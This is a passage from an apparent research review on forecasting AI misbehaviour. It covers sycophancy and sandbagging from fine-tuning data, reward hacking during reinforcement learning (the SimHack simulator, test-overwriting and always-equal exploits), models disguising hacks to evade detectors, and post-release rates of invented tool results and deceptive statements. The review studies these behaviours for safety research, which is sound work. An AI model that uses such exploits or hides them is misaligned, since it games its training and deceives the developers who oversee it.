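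AlignmentForecastBench has no scores for any of these three methods. *Alignment Forecasting* explains that Wang and colleagues' method needs activations, which are unavailable for closed models such as GPT-4.1. It reports an AUROC of 0.41 for the closest substitute, the starting rate alone. But the starting rate doesn't use the training data, so this result is weak evidence about Wang and colleagues' method.

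### Removing harmful examples

A forecast is more useful if it helps the developer fix the data. *Alignment Forecasting* describes a filter that forecasts which failures a dataset will cause. The filter gives the forecast and its reasoning to a language model, which deletes examples that show those failures. The filter repeats these steps until no forecast exceeds its normal level.

The team first tested whether the forecasts help find bad examples, using a mixture of 500 sound examples, 250 sycophantic ones and 250 that showed sandbagging. With the forecasts, the language model found 21% of the sandbagging examples, the best result of any version, compared with 2% without them. Part of that difference came from the wording of the instructions, because the model found 9% with a more neutral prompt and no forecasts.

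The team then filtered 1,000 UltraChat examples that had already passed OpenAI's moderation. The filter deleted 244 of them, and for comparison the researchers deleted 244 at random. The table shows how many points fine-tuning added to the misaligned rate, averaged over 15 failures with any decreases counted as zero:

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
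| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based filtering beat no filtering on all three models, but random deletion did even better on GPT-4.1. Random deletion also doubled the harm on Qwen3.5-4B, which suggests that results may vary widely between fine-tuning runs. Most of the differences are small enough for that variation to explain them. Filtering had a clearer effect when the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, reducing the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron-3 Super.

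The benefit is less clear in conversation. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model talks to the model being tested for up to 30 turns and a judge rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the UltraChat data, and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tuned versions is indistinguishable from zero. In audits of 10 turns, the filtered version was slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

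The researchers suggest several explanations. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. It also judges whole datasets, while the filter has to judge single examples. Short conversations may not put enough pressure on the model to reveal a change. Ordinary UltraChat data may also contain too little harmful material for a filter to make much difference, which fits the finding that even unfiltered data caused no statistically clear rise in the audit scores. The researchers do not claim that the filter had any advantage in conversation over leaving the data alone.

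Filtering the data for one stage of training can also fail because the behaviour comes from another stage. Bhalla and colleagues removed questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training on the rest still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage. Another method keeps the examples but subtracts points from the reward for an unwanted concept. Across four models, this was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Their best methods produced a statistically reliable improvement on only one of the four specific problems, the invented links.

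### Other failures and training recipes

Multiple-choice questions make outcomes easy to measure and score, but choosing a flattering answer from a list is different from writing one. GPT-4o also drafted both the questions and the deliberately flawed training answers, and similarities in style could make a failure carry over to the test more easily than to real conversations. The researchers call the questions a proxy for behaviour. They showed that repeating the sampling would change only about 2% of the labels, but this stability doesn't establish that the labels measure the right thing.

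The forecaster can only assess failures that someone has already named, and it needs past runs to estimate how common each one is. The researchers propose using the breadth signal to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment. In the datasets they studied, the signal had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. They suggest withholding some failures during fitting to test whether the forecaster can still warn of them.

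A dataset's effect also depends on the training recipe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance. For models whose checkpoints are unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment. The four signals in *Alignment Forecasting* include neither the learning rate nor the number of steps, so the forecast would be the same for a short run at a low learning rate and a long run at a high one. The benchmark could not expose this weakness because it used one recipe per model.

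The researchers limit their claim to supervised fine-tuning and list larger datasets, pretraining and reinforcement learning as future work. Larger datasets mainly require more reading, but reinforcement learning is harder because there is no finished dataset to inspect before training.

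## Modelling how behaviour shifts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so its behaviour at one step shapes its training data at the next. This feedback can turn a trick that the model tries once in a thousand answers into its usual behaviour. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster needs to know how common the trick is at the start and how strongly the reward favours it.

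### How reward makes a rare behaviour common

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a score, called its reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The optimizer makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

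Suppose $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass the program's test and the others all get the same lower reward. Each passing answer then has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

A passing answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 answers, this is 3.75 if only one passes, 0.97 if eight pass, and 0 if all 16 pass. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that a reward hack is reinforced most strongly when few other answers to the same problem pass. Honest solutions also count as passes, so hacks are reinforced most on problems that the model rarely solves honestly.

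A simple growth equation illustrates what happens over many steps. It is a teaching example rather than a law that anyone has fitted to the runs below. If $p$ is the share of answers that hack and $s$ is a growth rate per step, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = s\,p\,(1-p).$$

The factor $p$ is there because training can only reinforce hacks that the model actually tries. The factor $1-p$ is there because a hack stops having an advantage once nearly every answer hacks. Under this equation the log-odds of hacking rise by $s$ at every step, so a behaviour that starts at $p_0$ reaches half of all answers after

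$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

steps.

| Starting rate | Growth rate $s$ | Steps to reach half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 69 |

A starting rate one tenth as high delays the onset by 46 steps, but doubling the growth rate more than makes up for it, so the starting rate alone does not determine when the onset occurs. The rise also comes with little warning. With a starting rate of 0.1% and $s = 0.05$, the rate is still below 1% at step 45, then climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 94 and 182.

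In real training, $s$ varies with the learning rate, how often the model's other answers fail, and luck. If 0.1% of answers are hacks and each step uses 256 answers, only 23% of steps contain a hack to reinforce. With 1,024 answers per step, 64% do. Hacking can start to rise at quite different times in two runs of the same recipe, so a good forecast gives a range of onset times.

### Predicting whether hacking will grow or shrink

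Li and colleagues tested a short-range forecast that predicts only the direction of change. They studied what happens when a developer can thoroughly check only some of the answers that pass a simpler test. Their runs lasted 40 steps and started from checkpoints where about a quarter of answers were hacks.

One of the two environments was a set of programming problems from LeetCode. An answer that passed the quick test earned 3.5, and code that ran but failed it earned 0.5. If a group contains four hacks and twelve failures, and the developer lowers the hacks' reward to 0.5 after the thorough check catches them, all 16 rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. If the developer lowers it to −2.5 instead, training discourages the hacks exactly as strongly as it would have encouraged them at 3.5.

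Li and colleagues made each forecast by sampling answers from the run's starting model and adding up the advantages that the hacks would receive under the planned checks. If the total was negative, they predicted that training would suppress hacking. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction in advance (81%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57 to 93%).

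The sign of the total was more informative than its size. One method of choosing which answers to check made the total more negative but worked less well in training. The forecast also failed when caught hacks received 0.5, because hacking spread to groups the checks did not cover. A single measurement of the push can go out of date as the model's behaviour changes, so predicting an onset a hundred steps away requires modelling those changes too.

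### SimHack

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe a simulator that does this. It forecasts the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. SimHack ignores the network's weights and tracks only how likely each kind of answer is on each training problem:

1. State. For every problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack, or something else. The starting values come from sampling the target model before reinforcement learning.
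2. Sampling. The recipe determines which problems come up at a step and how many answers the model writes to each. The simulator draws the outcomes at random. If the hack probability on a problem is 1%, a group of 16 answers contains a hack about 15% of the time.
3. Update. The simulator computes advantages for the outcomes it has drawn, much as GRPO would, and uses them to change the probabilities on every problem, including those not in the batch.

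Repeating the last two steps until the end of the planned run gives one simulated run. A hundred simulated runs give a distribution of onsets.

The update works on log-odds. For each problem, let $\Delta_t$ hold the changes since the start in the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, each relative to "something else". Leaving out a term that smooths the updates over time, the rule is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t.$$

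Here $\eta_t$ follows the recipe's learning-rate schedule, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The sampled outcomes determine $A_t$, which strengthens or weakens the changes so far, and $b_t$, which adds new ones. The rule reduces to the growth equation above if $A_t$ is zero, $\eta_t b_t$ is constant, and the model never solves the problem honestly.

With 992 problems and two behaviours, there are almost four million possible effects of one problem's outcomes on another's, too many to estimate separately from a few runs. SimHack gives each problem-behaviour pair two short lists of numbers, one as a "sender" and one as a "receiver", and computes the effect of one pair on another by multiplying the first pair's sender list by the second's receiver list. It fits these numbers to completed reference runs by maximising the probability of the outcomes recorded at each step.

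#### The runs

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs with 33 recipes, using two sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. The runs produced over 19.3 million answers to LeetCode problems and took about 9,000 hours of processor time. Each run contained one of two loopholes:

- Overwrite (305 runs): the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the code, but doesn't show it. The model can write its own `run_tests()`, and the grader accepts code that passes it.
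- Lazy (20 runs): the prompt shows a few example tests and asks for minimal code. The model can simply write in the expected outputs. An answer counts as a hack only if it passes all the visible examples and none of the other tests.

The runs confirmed that a model that hacks more at the start can reach the onset much later than one that hardly hacks at first. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem moved the onset considerably, even with the same starting model.

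#### Accuracy on new recipes

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe and the overwrite loophole. They then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model, each with ten real runs that had not been used to fit SimHack. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five, averaging the results over 100 random splits.

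| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Pinball loss for the 20th percentile | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because the share of answers with hacking never reached half. When that happens, the evaluation records the last step as the onset. The two methods' average errors on the other seven recipes were 12.9% and 26.9%.

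SimHack was fitted to a smaller model, yet its error is 48% of the error from forecasting with five real runs of the target recipe. Five runs give a noisy median, and the test exaggerates this noise because it uses five of the ten runs to forecast the other five. When the first five happen to hack late, the remaining five tend to be the early ones. If the test had used averages instead of medians, a forecaster who knew the average of all ten runs would have exactly half the error of the five-run forecast. SimHack's forecasts are therefore about as good as knowing the centre of the ten real runs. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that simulated runs are more informative than real ones.

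Eight recipes are too few to estimate the rank correlation precisely, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.97. SimHack also had almost no advantage at predicting the 20th percentile of onsets, which matters to a developer who wants to stop before most runs have started to hack. For the recipe with 32 answers per problem, SimHack's loss on this measure was nearly four times that of the five real runs.

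The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as the median onset of the reference runs or a growth equation with one fitted rate, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy depends on simulating each problem.

SimHack saves computing only if the developer compares many recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 processor-hours, against 49 for one run of the larger model. Measuring the starting state also required 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. That is around 20 times as many answers as the larger model generates in a training run of average length at the default setting. After that, simulating each further recipe for the same starting model takes almost no computing.

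#### Choosing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to look for an order of problems (a curriculum) that delays hacking. They simulated a set of orders, including some they had designed for this purpose, and picked the four most promising of these designs. They then trained real models with these four and with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last.

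On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later with the chosen designs, for example at about step 197 instead of step 100. Simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. Before the onset, accuracy on honest solutions was 4.7% higher in relative terms, for example 41.9% instead of 40%.

The experiment shows that the order of problems matters and that SimHack can help rank orders. It doesn't show how much SimHack contributed to the delay in hacking, because the real runs included no designs that SimHack had rejected. People had already designed the four orders to delay hacking, so picking four of their designs at random might have worked nearly as well.

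Training on the easiest problems first, a common choice in practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The paper suggests that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks. The advantage formula supports this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides related evidence. It tested five finished models in text-based games, and most hacked more often as the games became harder.

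#### Other environments and hidden hacks

SimHack can't forecast the effect of a problem that is missing from its reference runs, because it has no sender or receiver numbers for that problem. All the target recipes drew on the same pool of problems as the reference runs. A developer who adds new problems halfway through training, or moves from short programs to long tasks with many tools, would need new reference runs.

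Other work supports using past runs from the same environment. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tries to predict which problems a new reinforcement-learning run will help a model solve. Gains in one earlier checkpoint predicted this better than the best signal from the base model in all 8 held-out runs in one set and 9 of 10 in another. A larger collection of unrelated runs can be much less useful. When Zhao and colleagues gave one of their trained forecasters more public runs, its skill on reward curves fell from −0.08 to −0.64.

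Both of Deng and colleagues' models belong to the Qwen3 family, which may not be typical. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, reports that hacking was harder to produce by reinforcement learning than expected. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. SimHack learned the effects between problems from Qwen3, so its estimates of them could be too weak for another family.

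SimHack also depends on a detector that labels each answer correctly. This is easy for its loopholes, because a program can check whether an answer contains its own `run_tests()` and whether it passes the hidden tests. Less obvious hacks are harder to detect. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for hack detectors, reports that fine-tuning a detector improved its average AUROC but made it worse on some sources, with the largest drop on School of Reward Hacks, a held-out collection. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to disguise their hacks if developers penalize detected hacks. The measured rate of hacking could then fall while the true rate rises, and a simulator fitted to the measured rate would miss the increase.

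### Signs of hacking in the early checkpoints

A developer who has already started a run can also test its early checkpoints. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that a model understands how to cheat before it cheats often. They trained models on programming problems whose incomplete tests allowed three kinds of exploit.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests the solution might exploit. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Scores for judging correctness rose first, then scores for predicting test results, then scores for reasoning about exploits, and all three rose before hacking became frequent. When a checkpoint had high scores but rarely hacked, later checkpoints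 hacked often.

In one example, the model at step 40 submitted an object that compares as equal to anything and apparently treated this as a valid solution. At step 140 it used the same trick, but it wrote in its reasoning that the trick did not solve the problem and that the tests would accept it anyway.

These scores can show a difference that the behaviour rate doesn't. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the model stopped hacking openly but its scores stayed high. Hacking returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward. A persistence forecast made while the model wasn't openly hacking would have been badly wrong.

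It is less clear how well the scores would forecast hacking in new runs. As with the warning signs for grokking, the scores have to separate runs in which the model later hacks from runs in which it doesn't. Beigi and colleagues also trained models with the loopholes closed and with random rewards, as useful controls. They kept separate problems for training, probing and final testing, but reliably estimating forecasting accuracy also requires separate runs.

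EleutherAI has tried to measure exploits that are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The researchers start the model's reasoning with text that makes an exploit more likely, then correct for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. If an opening leads to an exploit half the time, but the model writes that opening only once in 100,000 answers, the opening adds 0.0005 percentage points to the exploit rate.

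Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the types of exploit that later emerged from those that did not. An error of that size would ruin a forecast of the onset, since underestimating a small starting rate by a factor of 100 in the growth equation with $s = 0.05$ delays the predicted onset by 92 steps. But if every estimate is too low by the same factor, their order is still correct. EleutherAI warns that its prediction task may be unrealistic and that the method still needs testing in real reinforcement-learning runs.

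### Over-optimisation

A reward can also become misleading gradually, without the model settling on any single trick. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between what developers want, $r^*$, and the reward they can compute, $\tilde r$. Early in training the two usually rise together. As training pushes the model towards answers unlike those used to build the reward, $\tilde r$ can keep rising while $r^*$ falls.

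Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, optimized language models against these imitations, and tracked the true score. They measured how far a model $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by

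$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average, over answers written by the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write that answer than the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

which rises to a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. For the simpler method of sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the curve was $R(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the imitation reward model, which suggested that developers could predict over-optimisation from smaller experiments.

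Predicting the peak from the beginning of one run is much harder. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ is either 0.3 or 0.4. At $d = 2$ the true rewards are 1.58 and 1.45, a difference of 9%. But the peaks are at $d = 10.3$ and $d = 4.5$, which correspond to KL divergences of 106 and 20. A small error in measuring the true reward early in the run therefore causes a large error in the predicted peak. The curves describe reward as a function of distance, so predicting when the peak will occur also requires a forecast of how fast $d$ will increase.

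Later work found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of answers passing the flawed tests climbed to 0.86, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. This fall came largely from specific exploits spreading through the answers, the process that SimHack models. Distance from the starting model is a poor guide to this kind of hacking, because a few added lines can fool a test.

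He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that come from the model itself, such as a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to one question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%. The majority answer is usually wrong, so training reinforces it, and the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls to zero. On questions where the majority answer is right, training improves accuracy. Across all the methods they tested, performance rose and then collapsed.

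He et al. found that the starting model, rather than engineering choices, determined when the collapse came. Deng et al. found that the training recipe strongly affected when hacking began. These results are compatible because the rewards are different. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself amplifies preferences it already has, so those preferences largely determine the outcome. To exploit a loophole in a test, a model first has to find it, and the recipe affects how soon it does so and how strongly honest solutions compete. He et al. also use the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with known correct answers.

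Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model. This discourages the model from changing much, but only if the penalty is large enough. Deng and colleagues' default recipe included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and reward hacking still became dominant in many runs.

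### Language drift

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model writes. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) examines why this reasoning sometimes becomes strange or unreadable when rewards depend only on whether the final answer is correct.

They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human writing $P$ to the model $\pi$, over prompts $x$:

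$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

Sullivan and Koller prove three results under simplifying assumptions:

- Reinforcement learning places no upper limit on drift. The reward ignores the reasoning, so the reasoning can change without lowering the reward.
- Supervised fine-tuning does have a limit. It penalizes a model for giving very low probability to the example texts, which keeps the model within a fixed distance of them and therefore of human writing.
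- Any cap on drift also caps the reward. A model that earns the highest possible reward always gives the most likely correct answer, and human writing is more varied than that.

These theorems are limited evidence about readability, because their measure of drift becomes large whenever a model almost never writes something that people do write, even if everything it writes is normal. Suppose people use two phrasings equally often and a model uses the second only once in a million times. The model's drift is 6.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the model uses the second phrasing less, although a reader would notice nothing wrong.

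The third theorem has a similar weakness, because the required drift can occur entirely in the final answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that combined typical human reasoning with correct answers would be using the words with a different meaning. They also note that the theorem doesn't show how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and in practice the amount may be very small.

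To compare the two training methods, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using five random seeds for each model and method, for 30 runs in total. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at various points and had three other language models guess the trained model's final answer without seeing the question. Fewer correct guesses mean the reasoning is harder to follow.

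| Model | Accuracy before training (first answer / last answer) | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy, and a negative value means reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. This happened with Llama and Gemma but not with Qwen. The base models kept writing new questions after answering the one they were asked, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task requires behaviour the model doesn't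 yet have.

Three models are weak support for that conclusion, since only one could do the task at the start, and it differs from the others in many ways. Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage in this comparison, because it trained the models to imitate readable worked solutions. The measure also depends on where the answer appears, so a model that works out its total only in the last line will seem less readable than one that does so halfway through. Sullivan and Koller say that the drift in these small models was milder than in some frontier models, and they plan to test more datasets.

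They also tested whether models trained identically except for the seed could follow one another's reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models did this less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. This is a problem for forecasts based on past runs. SimHack works because hacking on the same problems develops similarly from run to run, but an earlier run may not show how a new run's model will reason, even with the same starting model and data.

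## Forecasting behaviour after release

A released model's behaviour can change for several reasons, even while its weights stay fixed. Each source of change needs its own kind of forecast, because different past data remain relevant:

| What changes | What stays roughly the same | Suitable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The texts and questions people bring | Weights | Scores on the most recent material, smoothed if they are noisy |
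| The model behind a product name | What users ask | Recent conversations replayed with the new model |
| The number of queries | Weights and kinds of query | Extrapolation from the riskiest queries in a test |
| The length of a conversation | Weights | The usual level for that kind of conversation |
| Stored memory | Weights | Replays with memories of different ages |
| Weights that learn from users | Very little | Repeated tests, as in a training run |

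### New material for the same weights

A model that classifies patents by subject will be given patents next year for inventions that did not exist when its developer tested it. Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by sorting test questions by date. Their 12 datasets include news from 2007 to 2020, US patents from 2006 to 2024, court decisions, medical abstracts and software vulnerabilities. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without reasoning, and counted these as 19 models.

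Each model's weights were the same for every question, so its scores on 2012 and 2020 patents could differ only because the patents differed. Whether scores rose or fell on more recent material depended on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, tested separately, did better on questions about more recent news but worse at identifying the paper cited in a recent scientific passage.

Each forecaster received a model's scores for all earlier periods and predicted its score for the next period. Benchmarks usually pool questions of all ages into one score, which corresponds to the historical mean. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained in advance to forecast time series, and LiveCodeBench is a separate set of dated programming problems.

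| Forecaster | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Persistence had 35% lower error than the historical mean for yearly forecasts and 20% lower error for monthly ones. Chronos-2 hardly improved on persistence for yearly forecasts, with a skill of 0.03. Every time-series method beat persistence for monthly forecasts, and Chronos-2 had a skill of 0.23.

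Measurement noise probably explains much of this difference. The legal dataset has 10,000 yes-or-no questions per year. If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is 0.4 points for its yearly score and 1.4 points for a monthly score based on a twelfth of the questions. Unlike persistence, smoothing reduces this noise.

On LiveCodeBench, with 28 models and 1,055 problems from two years, persistence cut the error by 45.1%. It still cut the error by 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, both to make the forecasts and to compute the scores being forecast. Inflated scores on older problems that the models had seen in training therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction. When every month had the same number of problems, the reduction was 37%. The forecasts required twelve months of history, so they covered at most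 twelve target months.

Scores gradually become less useful for forecasting as they age. After Thomas and colleagues merged related LiveCodeBench models into 20 families, using a score from one month earlier as the forecast gave an average error of 8.2 points, compared with 18.7 points for a score from a year earlier.

The forecasts also affect which model a user should choose. On a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best historical mean in all 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Across the datasets, forecasts that took time into account roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than 2 points of accuracy.

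Persistence led to worse monthly choices between models than the historical mean did, even though its forecasts were more accurate. If a month's questions are unusually hard, every model scores lower, and a forecast error shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking. After Thomas and colleagues removed the shared part of the error, persistence's monthly advantage over the historical mean shrank from 20% to 3%, and Chronos-2's shrank from 38% to 23%.

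All these tests measure ability or how well a model follows instructions. The same method would work for flattery if a tester had user messages with dates, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller.

### New versions under the same name

A user who relies on a hosted model may not know when the provider replaces it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task.

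Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that some of the results reflected changed formatting rather than lost ability. In the coding test, the June version often put formatting marks around its programs. The test ran the raw answer, so even a correct program could fail. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy on prime numbers to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step.

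The change still affected anyone whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly. A line of code that removes the formatting marks fixes a formatting change, but a loss of ability may require another model. A tester can distinguish the two by scoring each answer twice, once as written and once with the formatting removed.

Two measurements three months apart also can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) addresses this with a dataset of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, collected both monthly and daily.

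An outside user can rarely predict how a replacement model will behave, but can allow for the chance of a replacement. If a provider has replaced a model about once every three months, at irregular times, the chance of at least one replacement in the next three months is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%. A sensible forecast is centred on the latest reading, with a range widened to reflect how much earlier replacements changed the result. After a replacement, readings from the old version are of limited use.

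### Replaying conversations with the next model

The developer can do better, because it has the new model before release and records of what users asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI used both to forecast the behaviour of its GPT-5 models in ChatGPT:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
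2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet named.
4. Have a grader, in this case GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, label each reply for every known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The main test forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 from conversations with GPT-5.2. These are five of the results, per 100,000 replies:

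| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

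The replay correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. For calculator hacking, in the last row, its estimate was off by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease, but the rate increased.

Across all 20 categories, the replay did no better than persistence, which here means assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The replay was closer in 11 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the replay would do better. They point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But persistence must do badly in categories that changed a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be.

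The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The evidence is better for predicting the direction of change, which persistence can't do. Over the three releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which reuse prompts that provoked failures in the past, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses were ties, because those tests found no extremist content in any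 version.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It made those for GPT-5.4 without knowing the outcome, though not entirely before release. It filed a first set before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and filed a new set the day before anyone looked at the results. The team then found two mistakes in the figures for the competing forecasts. Both had favoured the replay, and the paper reports the corrected results.

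Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the errors by having GPT-5.4 also answer messages from its own later conversations. This should have removed most of the error if outdated messages were the main problem, but the largest errors remained. They therefore came mainly from differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect imitation of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, a difference in how the software generated replies.

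Tool use remains hard to replay, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to delete real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model had none of this help, the rate was 11.6%.

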